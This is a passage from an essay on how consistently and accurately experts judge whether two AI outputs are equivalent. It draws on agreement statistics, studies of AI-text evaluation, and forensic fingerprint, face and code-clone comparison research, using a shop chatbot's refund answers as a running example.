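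The more reluctant expert would flag about 87 of the same pairs as different, and 40% of those flags would be right. But this expert would miss 15 real differences instead of five. Whether that is better depends on which error does more harm. In a plagiarism check, "same" is the rare verdict, and this arithmetic applies to accusations of copying.

A test with equal numbers of different and equivalent pairs would hide all this. With 500 of each, 82% of the first expert's flags would be right. That figure won't carry over to a real audit, but the hit rate and false-alarm rate may, if the pairs are similarly hard and the expert keeps the same cut-off.

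Kappa also changes with the base rate, the share of pairs that truly differ, even when the experts' skill stays the same. Suppose two experts each label 90% of the truly different pairs and 20% of the equivalent pairs as different, and their mistakes are independent. If half the pairs truly differ, their kappa is about 0.49. If 5% differ, it is about 0.13. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* does a similar calculation for raters with fixed error rates and finds that kappa becomes noticeably misleading once one category covers more than 60% of the items.

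That makes fixed pass marks for agreement hard to defend. On a widely cited scale, kappa above 0.61 counts as "substantial". Krippendorff sets the minimum alpha at 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Caban proposes 0.80 for evaluations that decide whether a system can be released. A low score is a good reason to investigate, but a team could raise its score just by adding obviously different pairs to the batch.

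### Where a true answer can come from

Measuring experts' hit rates and false-alarm rates requires correct answers that don't come from the experts being tested. Researchers often settle for consensus. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, for instance, two annotators judged each item separately, discussed their disagreements and used the result as the standard for grading AI models. Discussion can correct one annotator's slip, but if both overlook the same detail, such as a deadline, the mistake becomes part of the standard.

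One alternative is to plant the differences. A researcher copies an answer, changes "30 days" to "14 days", and records the pair as different. For an equivalent pair, the researcher changes the wording but keeps every instruction. Huang and colleagues could be certain of the correct answers because a computer set the direction of the dots. With text, somebody still has to decide that the planted change matters for the audit and that the rewording doesn't. Planted changes can also be easier to spot than natural ones, and experts who expect them may look harder than usual. The test also needs many pairs, because an expert who catches 45 of 50 planted differences has a hit rate of 90% but a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%.

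Researchers can also sample one model twice. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model will produce two different sets of answers to the same questions. If an auditor compares the sets and concludes that the model's behaviour has changed, that is a false "different". This is an easy way to measure false "different" verdicts on realistic text, but it can't measure false "same" verdicts, because the model hasn't changed. It also doesn't work for single pairs of answers, because two answers from the same model can differ in substance. The model might give customers 30 days in one answer and 14 in the other, and an auditor who called those answers different would be right.

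Later events sometimes show whether a verdict was correct. If a shop refuses refunds to customers who followed the new chatbot's advice, the old and new answers evidently weren't equivalent. Such evidence reflects real consequences, but it comes late and covers only some pairs. A wrong deadline causes no complaints if nobody tries to return a kettle on day 20, so a lack of complaints doesn't prove that a verdict of "same" was correct.

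### How often researchers measure reliability properly

Caban's August 2026 review examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Of these, 26 (47%) reported no agreement measure that corrects for chance. Another 11 used a measure that didn't fit their design, five gave only raw agreement, and two chose a suitable measure but didn't explain how to interpret it. The remaining 11 (20%) used a suitable measure and explained their choice.

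Some of the mismatches come from confusing basic concepts. Four papers ran one model several times, which shows its repeatability, but applied a measure of agreement between raters. Of the papers that gave only raw agreement, one reported 95.9% for judgements of whether a web agent had succeeded. With that much raw agreement, kappa could be high or near zero, depending on how often the agents succeeded.

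The review can't show how common these faults are in the field, because Caban chose papers to illustrate different kinds of failure. Five of the 55 papers did no rating of their own, and 39 of the other 50 (78%) fell short. The count of 26 also includes well-known tests that score agents with a fixed rule, such as running a piece of code to see if it works. Such tests have no second rater, so they need evidence that the rule is accurate.

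Caban measured the reliability of his own coding by classifying all 55 papers himself and having three language models classify them independently. The four raters reached an alpha of 0.83 on which measure a paper reported, but only 0.55 on whether the paper had used a suitable measure properly. The second figure is below Caban's own minimum of 0.67, and the raters' estimates of the failure rate ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. High repeatability didn't guarantee agreement, even on the easier question. Each model gave the same code in at least 95% of repeated runs, but Caban's alpha was 0.92 with one model and 0.75 with another.

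The raters could read the name of a measure in the paper, but they had to judge whether it suited the study. Auditors can probably expect a similar gap between their verdicts on deadlines and on tone.

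## What studies of AI outputs show about expert agreement

Researchers have often had people compare AI-written texts, but usually to answer a narrower question than whether two texts are basically the same. Pfohl and colleagues came closest to an audit, because their health experts compared pairs of chatbot answers and recorded how they differed. Gupta and Pruthi had researchers compare AI-written documents with papers they might have copied. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, had people check whether reworded test questions kept their meaning. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected thousands of opinions about which of two answers was better.

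| Study | Who judged | What they decided | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfohl and colleagues | 11 physicians and 9 health equity experts | How two medical answers differ, and whether they show bias | Agreement within each profession |
| Gupta and Pruthi | 13 researchers in language technology | How closely a document matches earlier papers | Whether the earlier papers' authors backed the expert |
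| Faghih and colleagues | 5 annotators | Whether two questions ask the same thing | Agreement between people and an automatic check |
| Jiang and colleagues | 25 annotators per item | Which of two answers is better | How widely preferences vary |

### Physicians and equity experts compare medical answers

For each counterfactual pair in the health equity study, raters read both questions and both answers and then had to decide three things:

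1. Do the ideal answers to the two questions differ? The choices were yes, no and unsure.
2. How do the actual answers differ? The choices were nearly identical, similar content in a clearly different form, different content in a similar form, and different in both.
3. Do the questions and answers, taken together, indicate bias? Raters who said yes also picked the kind of bias from a list.

The second item is a judgment of whether two outputs are the same or different, made separately for content and form. The shop's answers A and B would count as similar in content but different in form, and A and C as different in content but similar in form.

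The first item matters because two answers sometimes should differ. The ideal answer to a question about calculating kidney function is the same whatever the patient's race, so identical answers are reassuring. But the most likely cause of a fever may depend on where the patient lives, so identical answers for patients in different places could be a mistake.

Pfohl and colleagues had three raters from each profession judge each of 102 pairs, and measured agreement with free-marginal kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. They describe kappa as generally modest and alpha as generally poor across all their rating tasks. On the counterfactual pairs, physicians agreed with each other more than equity experts did, by both measures, about whether the ideal answers differed and how the actual answers differed. On bias, the two professions had similar kappas, but the equity experts had a higher alpha.

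The result on bias may reflect alpha's sensitivity to uneven splits between verdicts more than the experts' skill. Physicians reported bias in 12.7% of their judgements and equity experts in 18.3%. If raters within each group had agreed 80% of the time, free-marginal kappa would be 0.60 for both groups, but alpha would be about 0.10 for the physicians and 0.33 for the equity experts.

That can't explain why physicians did better by both measures on the other two items, and Pfohl and colleagues don't single out a cause. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that the physicians had more training in common. All of them worked in family, general, internal or emergency medicine. The equity experts came from fields as different as social work, epidemiology, health communication and podiatry, and only five of the nine had medical training. Whether the ideal answer depends on a patient's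 race or location is partly a clinical question, so people with the same clinical training might well agree on it more often.

The equity experts were also more likely to say that the ideal answers differed. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the two professions may disagree because physicians look first to biology and equity experts to social circumstances. They do not offer this as a reason for disagreement within each profession. If they are right, a physician and an equity expert could interpret a pair of answers the same way and still disagree about whether the model had treated the patients fairly.

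When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they judged most of the actual answers to be similar in content. They reported more bias in the pairs whose content differed. These judgments are consistent with each other, but that is weak evidence that they were right, since the same person answered all three questions. Someone who wrongly saw a difference in content could easily see bias too.

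The rate of bias also depended on how the researchers combined the raters' verdicts. It rose significantly when they counted a pair as biased if even one of the three raters said so. For example, if three physicians each flagged 12.7% of pairs independently, at least one of them would flag about 33% of the pairs, but two or more would flag only 4%. A rate of bias in an audit report is therefore hard to interpret without the rule for combining verdicts.

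The 102 pairs are also less varied than 102 unrelated pairs would be, because they came from 42 questions. Each question appeared in about five pairs on average, so a rater who misread one answer could repeat the mistake in several verdicts.

Physicians took a median of 1.09 minutes per item and equity experts took 1.16, and the quickest ratings took two or three seconds. These times cover every task in the study, including judgements of single answers, so rating the counterfactual pairs may have taken longer.

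Pfohl and colleagues had no answer key, but a small part of their study hints at how accurate the raters were. Five physicians and five equity experts judged each answer on its own for nine questions that an earlier project had used to test whether models repeat racial myths in medicine. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, only one physician and one equity expert flagged it. Most raters also failed to flag answers that recommended an outdated kidney formula that adjusts for race.

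In the skin-thickness case, four out of five raters in each group agreed on the wrong verdict. A majority vote would have cleared the answer, and the high agreement would have made that verdict look reliable. Nine questions are too few to estimate an error rate, and the raters judged single answers, not pairs. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that their procedure may be less sensitive than they would like, and they mention fatigue and the wide range of concepts as possible reasons.

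### When experts expect copying

Gupta and Pruthi recruited experts to look for copying, and source authors confirmed it in 24% of the documents. In an earlier project, experts had rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human-written ones. That project released four AI-written proposals as examples, and two were among the confirmed cases of copying.

Telling the experts to presume plagiarism may have made their verdicts more accurate, by making them search harder and find sources that others would miss. It may also have led them to accept looser resemblances as copying and so make false accusations.

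To separate the two effects, researchers would need documents they knew to be original, or at least a comparison group written by humans, but this study had neither. If the experts had also scored human-written proposals and 20% had received a confirmed 4 or 5, the 24% for AI-written documents would be unremarkable, but it would be alarming if only 2% of the human proposals had scored that high.

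The check with source authors removed some false accusations, but these authors weren't neutral judges. Each was told that an expert suspected a particular document of copying their work, and some may have welcomed the credit. Their confirmation is therefore better evidence that they agreed with the expert than that the expert was right.

Of the study's 50 documents, 36 were new proposals that a model wrote on topics the experts had named. Each expert received five proposals on their own topic and chose three to score. If they tended to choose the ones that looked familiar, the study overstates how common copying is. The other 14 documents were papers and proposals that earlier projects had published as showcases. Source authors confirmed copying in five of those 14 (36%) and in seven of the 36 new proposals (19%), but the samples are too small to establish that copying was more common in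 the showcases.

The experts came from the professional networks of Gupta and Pruthi, and 69% were PhD students or recent graduates. Only one expert scored each new proposal, so the study can't show how often two experts would agree about the same proposal.

### Checking reworded questions

Faghih and colleagues asked annotators for the simplest same-or-different judgment in any of these studies. Annotators saw two questions and answered yes or no to whether both "ask the exact same thing", meaning that one could replace the other without changing the desired answer. This evidence is indirect because the annotators compared questions, not a system's answers, and Faghih and colleagues don't present them as experts when describing the check.

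The purpose was to find out how much a model's success depends on wording. A language model wrote several versions of each test question. A program discarded any version that shared more than 80% of its words with the original. Two other language models then judged whether each remaining version meant the same as the original, and a further program checked that each question implied the other. The annotators looked at 1,072 pairs that had passed all these steps:

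| Test | Pairs | Human verdict matched the automatic one |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 460 | 96.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 232 | 98.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 380 | 97.7% |

These high figures don't measure agreement among people, because the researchers divided the pairs among five annotators and only one person judged each pair. The automatic check had already accepted every pair as equivalent, so an annotator who wrote "yes" every time without reading would have matched it 100% of the time. The annotators rejected about 28 of the 1,072 pairs, but we can't tell from the figures how many faulty pairs they missed or how many good rewordings the automatic check had discarded.

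The people also never saw pairs that look almost identical but differ in one important detail, because the program discarded new versions that were too similar to the original. A false "same" seems most likely on these pairs. For example, a question about how many days a customer has to return a kettle and a version about getting her money back on one share about 90% of the shorter question's words, so the program would have discarded the new version.

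Even so, the check is good enough for the conclusion it supports. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B was right on one attempt and wrong on another 6.6% of the time when it answered the same wording twice, and 17.2% of the time when it answered two different wordings. The annotators rejected 2% of the TruthfulQA rewordings. At that rate, about 4% of comparisons between two rewordings would include a faulty one, which could explain at most four points of the 10.6-point gap. To explain the whole gap, more than 5% of the rewordings would have to be faulty, and every faulty one would have to change whether the model was right.

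Likewise, the error rate an auditor can accept in sameness verdicts depends on the size of the effect the audit reports. An error rate of 2% matters little for a 10-point finding but could account for all of a 2-point one.

### Equal quality is not the same content

Jiang and colleagues collected more human opinions on AI answers than the other studies. They took 50 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and chose 10 pairs of answers to each. Twenty-five people then said which answer in each pair was better and how strongly they preferred it, for a total of 12,500 preferences. The researchers also collected 18,750 quality ratings of single answers.

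People often disagreed about which answer was better, and on some pairs the votes were split almost evenly among the options. That isn't evidence that they would disagree about whether two answers are basically the same. Someone may find a river metaphor and a thief metaphor equally good without thinking they are the same metaphor. People can also prefer different answers without either person being mistaken, since tastes differ.

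Jiang and colleagues measured similarity with a program that turned each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and compared the lists. A score of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average scores between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers call this convergence an "Artificial Hivemind". None of their 31,250 human labels records whether a person thought two answers were basically the same, so the labels can't show whether readers would judge answers with a score of 0.8 that way.

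*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a later critique, suggests that a high similarity score means less than it seems to. Using answers from the original study, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues identified pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, first by grouping the embeddings and then by having a language model read the text. The median similarity score for these pairs was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second, and 32% and 20% of them, respectively, scored above 0.8. If the labels are right, an auditor who used 0.8 as the cut-off would wrongly label between a fifth and a third of these pairs as the same.

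The convergence may still be real despite the critique. Pairs of answers to the same request in the original study scored above 0.8 roughly two to three times as often as pairs labeled as having different ideas. But no people checked those labels, so the dispute is between two automatic ways of judging sameness.

The number of different answers in a batch also depends heavily on the method used to count them. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors about time and saw two main groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 metaphors from other models in the same project. Three grouping methods produced 42, five and four groups. A language model identified a river in 90.2% of the texts, but 144 different comparisons overall.

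Written criteria could remove some of the difficulty, for example by specifying whether an answer that lists a river, a weaver and a thief is the same as one that gives only a river. In a new set of 750 metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 132 answers listed several metaphors. With these lists included, the variety was equivalent to about 6.2 equally common metaphors. It fell to about 1.9 when the researchers kept only answers that committed to one metaphor. Two auditors who agreed about every metaphor but treated the lists differently would therefore report very different levels of variety.

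Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to find out how much human answers vary. They collected online workers' answers to three requests, but left out all the answers because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Researchers who recruit online raters to judge whether two outputs are basically the same run a similar risk, because a rater can give the pair to a chatbot and copy its verdict.

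### Conditions nobody tested

None of these studies was designed to measure repeatability, although a test would be easy to add. The physicians in the health equity study rated a median of 344 items each, and the researchers could have shown each of them 30 earlier pairs again without telling them. An expert who gave the same verdict both times on 27 of the 30 pairs would have a repeatability of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 97%.

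Measuring experts' accuracy requires pairs with known answers. Gupta and Pruthi made 480 such pairs by having GPT-4o turn published papers into disguised research proposals. They used the pairs to test automatic plagiarism detectors but not their experts. If they had shown experts some of these pairs mixed with pairs of unrelated proposals and papers, they could have measured how often experts recognise a copy and how often they wrongly call an original proposal a copy.

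Every rater in these studies had some criteria for sameness, and even the annotators who compared questions had a one-line definition of "the same". So no study compared the same experts' verdicts with and without criteria. No study compared their verdicts after ten seconds and after ten minutes, either. The raters also weren't working on a real audit, where a verdict of "different" might delay a product and the company that sells it might be paying the auditor.

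## What fingerprint, face and code comparison show about expert verdicts

Fingerprint examiners decide whether one finger left two prints, and facial examiners decide whether two photographs show one person. Researchers who collect the prints or photographs themselves know the true answer, so they can count the examiners' errors. They have also tested how examiners judge a pair when they see it a second time, or for only two seconds. This evidence is indirect, because none of these experts judged AI outputs.

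Researchers usually test expert verdicts with black-box studies. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* explains that examiners in these studies judge pairs for which the correct answer is already known. Researchers record each examiner's decision but don't examine how the examiner reached it.

### How often fingerprint examiners are wrong

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, tested 169 practising examiners with a median of 10 years' experience. Each examiner had several weeks to compare about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair had one print like those found at crime scenes, often smudged or partial, and one taken from a known person. To make the non-matching pairs hard, the researchers searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for similar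 prints.

The examiners made six false matches, or false "same" verdicts, in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.1%. They made far more false "different" verdicts, wrongly ruling out 7.5% of the true matches they compared, and 85% of the examiners did so at least once. Yet 65% of participants said they were unaware of ever having wrongly ruled out a match since their training. According to Ulery and colleagues, examiners work in a culture that treats a false match as the more serious error. This may have made them more willing to risk missing a match.

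A newer study used a larger FBI database, which can supply closer lookalikes. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, found similar error rates:

| | Ulery and colleagues, 2011 | Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 169 | 156 |
| Share of pairs that truly matched | 68% | 20% |
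| False matches, as a share of non-matching pairs | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Missed matches, as a share of all matching pairs shown | 5.3% | 4.2% |

(The 5.3% is lower than the 7.5% above because it also counts pairs that the examiners declined to compare.)

One participant made most of the false matches in the newer study, so a single careless or overconfident expert can dominate an error rate. Not everyone finished the study, as To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. The 156 examiners gave 14,224 of the expected 15,600 verdicts, so about 9% are missing. If those who stopped early were worse than average, the true error rates are higher than reported.

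These rates are also low partly because the examiners didn't have to decide every comparison. They could call a comparison inconclusive or reject the crime-scene print as unusable, and in the 2025 study they did one or the other for 33% of the matching pairs and 30% of the non-matching ones. An auditor who has to write "same" or "different" for every pair can't skip the hard ones, so should expect more errors.

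Examiners used this freedom very differently. In the 2011 study, the share of matching pairs on which an examiner reached any conclusion ranged from 15% to 64%. An average of 23 examiners saw each pair, and they all declared a match on only 10% of the matching pairs. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020), in *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?*, trace such differences to each examiner's unstated threshold for how much evidence is enough. This threshold is like the cut-off in Tversky's model, and it varies between examiners even in a trade with formal training and professional certification.

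A second examiner would probably have caught all six false matches in the 2011 study, since no two examiners made the same error. Missed matches were harder to catch because some pairs fooled many examiners. Ulery and colleagues estimate that two examiners would both wrongly rule out a match on 0.85% of matching pairs, compared with about 0.3% if their errors were independent. In the worst case, a badly distorted print led 15 of 18 examiners to say "different" about a true match, and none of the other three identified the match, so a majority vote would have confirmed the error.

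### When the same examiner looks again

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports a second test that 72 of the examiners took about seven months later. The researchers gave each of them 25 pairs from the first test without telling them they had seen the prints before.

The examiners repeated about nine in ten of their correct verdicts, and most of the verdicts they changed became "no conclusion" rather than the opposite verdict. Of 265 correct "match" verdicts, they repeated 236, gave no conclusion on 20 and wrongly changed nine to "different". Of 470 correct "different" verdicts, they repeated 426 and gave no conclusion on the other 44.

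Errors were much less stable. Examiners repeated 68 of 226 missed matches (30%) and none of the four false matches that the researchers could retest. A second look by the same person months later therefore caught about 70% of the missed matches, while a different examiner would have caught an estimated 81%. A delayed second reading is worth considering for an audit team with only one qualified person, though examiners also missed some matches the second time that they had found the first time.

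Most of the inconsistency came from hard pairs. When examiners had rated a pair as medium or easier, they repeated a match verdict 92% of the time, compared with 69% for pairs they had called difficult. Asking experts how hard a pair was is therefore an easy way to find verdicts that need checking, but it will miss some. In the first test, examiners had rated 13 of their 450 missed matches "very easy" or "obvious".

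Much of the disagreement between examiners came from inconsistency in each examiner's own verdicts. On non-matching pairs, examiners disagreed with their own earlier verdicts about 70% as often as with a colleague's. The time between verdicts seems to have mattered little. When deciding whether a crime-scene print was good enough to use for a match, examiners made the same decision again 92% of the time after a few days and 90% after seven months.

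When two auditors disagree, such as a physician and an epidemiologist, their different training may not fully explain why. If either would have answered differently the following week, some of the disagreement is noise, and the only way to measure how much is to have both judge the same outputs again.

### Face examiners, students and algorithms

Faces are a useful comparison because everyone has practice with them. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested how well five groups of people could judge whether difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from −3 (confident they were different people) to +3 (confident they were the same person). The professionals and the superrecognizers had three months, while the students took the test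 in one session.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. AUC is the probability that the judge rated a randomly chosen same-person pair higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Group | People | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
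| Facial reviewers, trained for faster and less rigorous checks | 30 | 0.87 |
| Superrecognizers, who have unusual natural ability | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

Fingerprint examiners compared faces better than students did but clearly worse than the three groups of face specialists. Their experience with fingerprints carried over only partly to faces, as Kahneman and Klein would expect.

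Job title and years of experience were poor guides to an individual's accuracy, so the way to find out whether a particular expert is accurate is to test that expert. Every group of face specialists included at least one person who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone who made no errors. Ulery and colleagues found no significant link between length of experience and accuracy in their 2011 test. Thompson et al. (2014), in *Expertise in fingerprint discrimination*, found that trainees with an average of 3.5 years' experience did about as well as qualified experts with an average of 17.5.

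Phillips and colleagues also ran four algorithms on the same test. The oldest, from 2015, scored 0.68, the same as the median student, and the newest, from 2017, scored 0.96. Those systems are old now, and their scores matter less than the results of combining them with people. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave a median AUC of 1.0, which was better than averaging two examiners. Four examiners together also reached 1.0, while ten students together reached only 0.88, less than one typical examiner. A perfect AUC doesn't guarantee perfect verdicts, because someone has to choose where on the scale "same" begins.

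Training and natural talent can produce similar accuracy but different rating habits. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports a later test in which seven superrecognizers scored 97%, forensic examiners 90% and students 82%. The difference between superrecognizers and examiners could easily be chance. But Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that trained examiners agreed with one another more and used the whole seven-point scale, whereas superrecognizers' ratings clustered at the confident ends. An audit team hired only for talent might reach accurate verdicts but express them in incompatible ways.

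### What two seconds are enough for

Thompson and Tangen (2014), in *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, came closest to testing quick verdicts. They showed pairs of prints to 20 fingerprint experts and 20 students, sometimes for two seconds and sometimes for 60. A third of the pairs matched, a third were similar prints from different people, and a third were prints from different people chosen at random. Participants could not answer "inconclusive."

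Their averages imply that the experts judged about 77% of pairs correctly after two seconds and about 96% after 60. The students improved from about 61% to 68%, but answering "no match" every time would have scored 67%.

With only two seconds to look, the experts still did far better than the students, especially on the lookalikes, although most of them had complained that they couldn't match prints so fast. But their error rate was roughly six times as high as with a full minute. The experts' lead over the students grew from about 16 points at two seconds to 29 points at 60 seconds, so hurrying them removed almost half their advantage.

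In another experiment, Thompson and Tangen changed the prints instead of the viewing time, adding so much visual noise that the small ridge details examiners are trained to compare disappeared. Thirteen experts still got 87% right, compared with 72% for students. The experts must have used something coarser than those details, perhaps the overall flow of the ridges. Thompson and Tangen conclude that much of the skill is rapid recognition built on thousands of past examples, and they doubt that examiners can accurately report why they reached a verdict. An auditor who quickly judges two AI outputs to be the same may likewise come up with the written reason afterwards.

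Facial examiners also do well under time pressure. Identity Week's *Study humans still trump machines on face recognition* reports that 27 examiners had either two or 30 seconds per pair and erred 7% of the time on the tests most like their daily work, about half the students' rate. The figure doesn't separate the two viewing times, so it can't show how the shorter one affected accuracy.

In *The Gist of the Abnormal* (2013), Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for a moment. The radiologists could say better than chance whether something was wrong, but they were poor at pointing to where. Similarly, an auditor might sense that the shop chatbot's answers A and C differ without noticing that the deadline changed. That feeling can help the auditor decide which pairs to reread, but it can't support a finding, because the developer will ask what the difference is.

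Comparing from memory is even less reliable. When Thompson and Tangen removed the first print and showed the second five seconds later, experts recognised only 54% of matches, though they correctly rejected 82% of lookalikes. After studying 50 prints and waiting five minutes, they did no better than students, and both groups were close to guessing. Ordinary text is easier to remember than ridge patterns, but an auditor who compares today's answer with last month's from memory still takes a risk they could avoid by putting both on the screen.

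People can see the general pattern of a fingerprint almost at once, but they have to read a text word by word. At an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, an auditor can read eight words in two seconds. That is enough for answer A, but answer B has 44 words and takes about 11 seconds. An auditor who judges B in two seconds has skipped most of it, possibly including the receipt.

### Verdicts that change with the story around the pair

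Experts' verdicts can also depend on what they are told about a case. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror and colleagues gave each of a few fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier in real casework. Most changed their verdict after being told that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identification.

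The sample was tiny, and in the repeat test by Ulery and colleagues, some verdicts changed even though examiners were told no story. But examiners in that test changed only about one match verdict in ten, or three in ten for pairs they found difficult, so ordinary inconsistency can't easily explain why a majority of the tiny sample changed their minds. Thompson and Tangen cite several later studies in which irrelevant case details swayed examiners.

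Knowing that one work was copied from another can make the two look more alike. In *Judging Similarity*, Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) asked members of the public how similar pairs of works were, the question that American juries answer in copyright trials. People who had learned that one work was copied from the other rated the same works as more similar. The participants were not experts, so the effect may differ in size among experts. Gupta and Pruthi feared the same bias when they told their experts to presume plagiarism.

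Auditors hear such stories all the time, though the stories don't change the content of the two answers a customer would read. An auditor may know which answer came from the new model, that a journalist has accused the company of bias, or that the developer expects to pass.

Forensic scientists' main remedy is to control what examiners learn and when. Under linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, an examiner studies the crime-scene print and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may later change that record within limits, but must document any changes. Information irrelevant to the comparison stays hidden from the examiner.

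An audit of the shop's chatbot could follow the same steps:

1. A colleague removes the model names, the dates and any mention of complaints.
2. The auditor reads one answer and writes down what it tells the customer to do.
3. The auditor reads the second answer, does the same, and gives a verdict.
4. The colleague reveals any further information that might matter, and the auditor records whether it changes the verdict and why.

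Step 2 would help with the ambiguous "about a month", because the auditor would have to interpret it before seeing the other answer.

There is less evidence for having examiners analyse the crime-scene print alone first than for the problem this is meant to solve. Dror and colleagues found in 2011 that having a comparison print in view changed how examiners analysed the crime-scene print, which supports this order. The software in Ulery and colleagues' test partly enforced it by making examiners judge whether the crime-scene print was usable before they saw the other print. But all the examiners worked in the same order, so the test can't show that the order prevented any errors. A better test would randomly assign examiners to the two procedures and compare their error rates on pairs where the correct answer is known.

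Critics also object that context is sometimes relevant. A fingerprint examiner may need to know what surface a print came from, because the surface can distort it. This objection is stronger for auditors, because the purpose of the audit determines which differences matter, and an auditor who doesn't know the purpose can't answer. Whoever decides what to hide can also make mistakes or have an interest in the result. The procedure takes time and a second member of staff, and some differences only become noticeable when two answers are side by side. An auditor may not think to write down that answer A omits sale items until reading about them in answer D.

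The mix of pairs can also distort verdicts, and hiding information doesn't help with this. People tend to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers looking for target objects in cluttered images missed a far larger share of them when targets were rare. An auditor who has read 300 harmless rewordings in a row is in much the same position when a changed deadline appears.

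The two fingerprint studies show no sign of this effect. True matches made up 68% of the pairs in the first study and only 20% in the second, yet examiners missed a slightly smaller share of them in the second. However, the studies used different prints and people, and nobody told the examiners in the second study how many matches to expect. A share of 20% is also far from rare, so the danger is probably greater in an audit where only one pair in 200 truly differs.

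### Code, where "same" has no physical meaning

Software engineers face a question much closer to the auditor's when they look for clones, which are stretches of code that duplicate each other. They look for clones because a fault in one copy usually needs fixing in all of them. Two pieces of code can be clones because a programmer copied one and renamed the variables or, on a broader definition, because two programmers independently wrote code that does the same job. No objective standard determines how much two pieces of code can differ and still be clones.

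Kapser and colleagues (2007), in *Subjectivity in Clone Judgment*, showed candidate code clones to leading clone researchers at a workshop. The experts often disagreed about whether a candidate was a clone. They mostly understood the code the same way but applied different criteria. For instance, one expert might require that a programmer had copied the code, while another might ask only whether merging the two pieces would be useful. More skill or time would not resolve that kind of disagreement.

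The study was small and used code written by people, but it resembles an auditor's unstructured judgement more closely than any fingerprint test does. The experts knew their field, could see both pieces of code in full and had no shared definition to work from.

A dispute over BigCloneBench, a large collection of Java code, shows what happens when researchers treat such verdicts as an answer key. Judges decided whether each piece of code performed a given function, such as copying a file. Any two pieces counted as clones if they were judged to perform the same function. Researchers later used these labels to train and test programs that detect similar code.

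In *BigCloneBench Considered Harmful for Machine Learning*, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2022) read a sample of the pairs whose text was least alike and concluded that most were not clones. The labelling method helps explain such errors. Suppose one program copies a file and another downloads a file, unpacks it, copies it and deletes the original. A judge could correctly say that both copy a file, but neither could replace the other. The shop's answers could be mislabelled in the same way if a judge checked only that each one "explains how to return a purchase". A, B and C would all pass, and the collection would record A and C as the same.

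Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul's verdicts are human judgements too, and someone with a looser definition of a clone would accept more of the pairs. Their verdicts can be checked only against such a definition, whereas a researcher who doubts a fingerprint label can check the record of whose finger made the print.

### Which audit verdicts resemble fingerprints

Fingerprint error rates can't serve as estimates for auditors, because the right verdict on the shop's answers A and B depends on the purpose of the audit, while whether two prints came from the same finger doesn't depend on what the examiner wants to know. The examiners' 0.1% rate also depends on long training (at least five years in an Australian police department, according to Thompson and Tangen) and on ridge patterns that stay the same. Auditors don't have that training, and the outputs they compare can change when a company releases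 a new model. They also usually lack the feedback they need to develop trustworthy intuition.

Some audit questions do have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's standards. Examples are whether two outputs give the same number of days and whether a document's author worked from a particular earlier paper, though the latter may be hard to establish. Researchers could test auditors on such questions in a black-box study like the one Ulery and colleagues ran on examiners, and the errors they counted would be real errors.

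Judging whether two AI outputs have the same tone, caution or approach to a problem is like judging whether two pieces of code are clones. Auditors can still be careless, and a repeat test would reveal it. But if two careful auditors disagree about whether "take your time" is condescending, a researcher can't say which of them is wrong until the audit has defined condescension.

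## Writing down what counts as the same

If two careful auditors disagree about condescension, no one can say which is wrong until someone defines the term. Writing a definition that auditors can use takes some care, and the evidence that written criteria make experts more consistent is mixed.

### Criteria for the returns example

Suppose the shop wants to replace its chatbot with a newer version, and auditors have to compare the old answers with the new ones. They could write their criteria in five steps:

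1. Name the decision that the verdict serves. The shop will hold back the new version if its answers would change what customers can return, or by when. Two answers are therefore the same if a customer who followed either one would do the same things by the same date.
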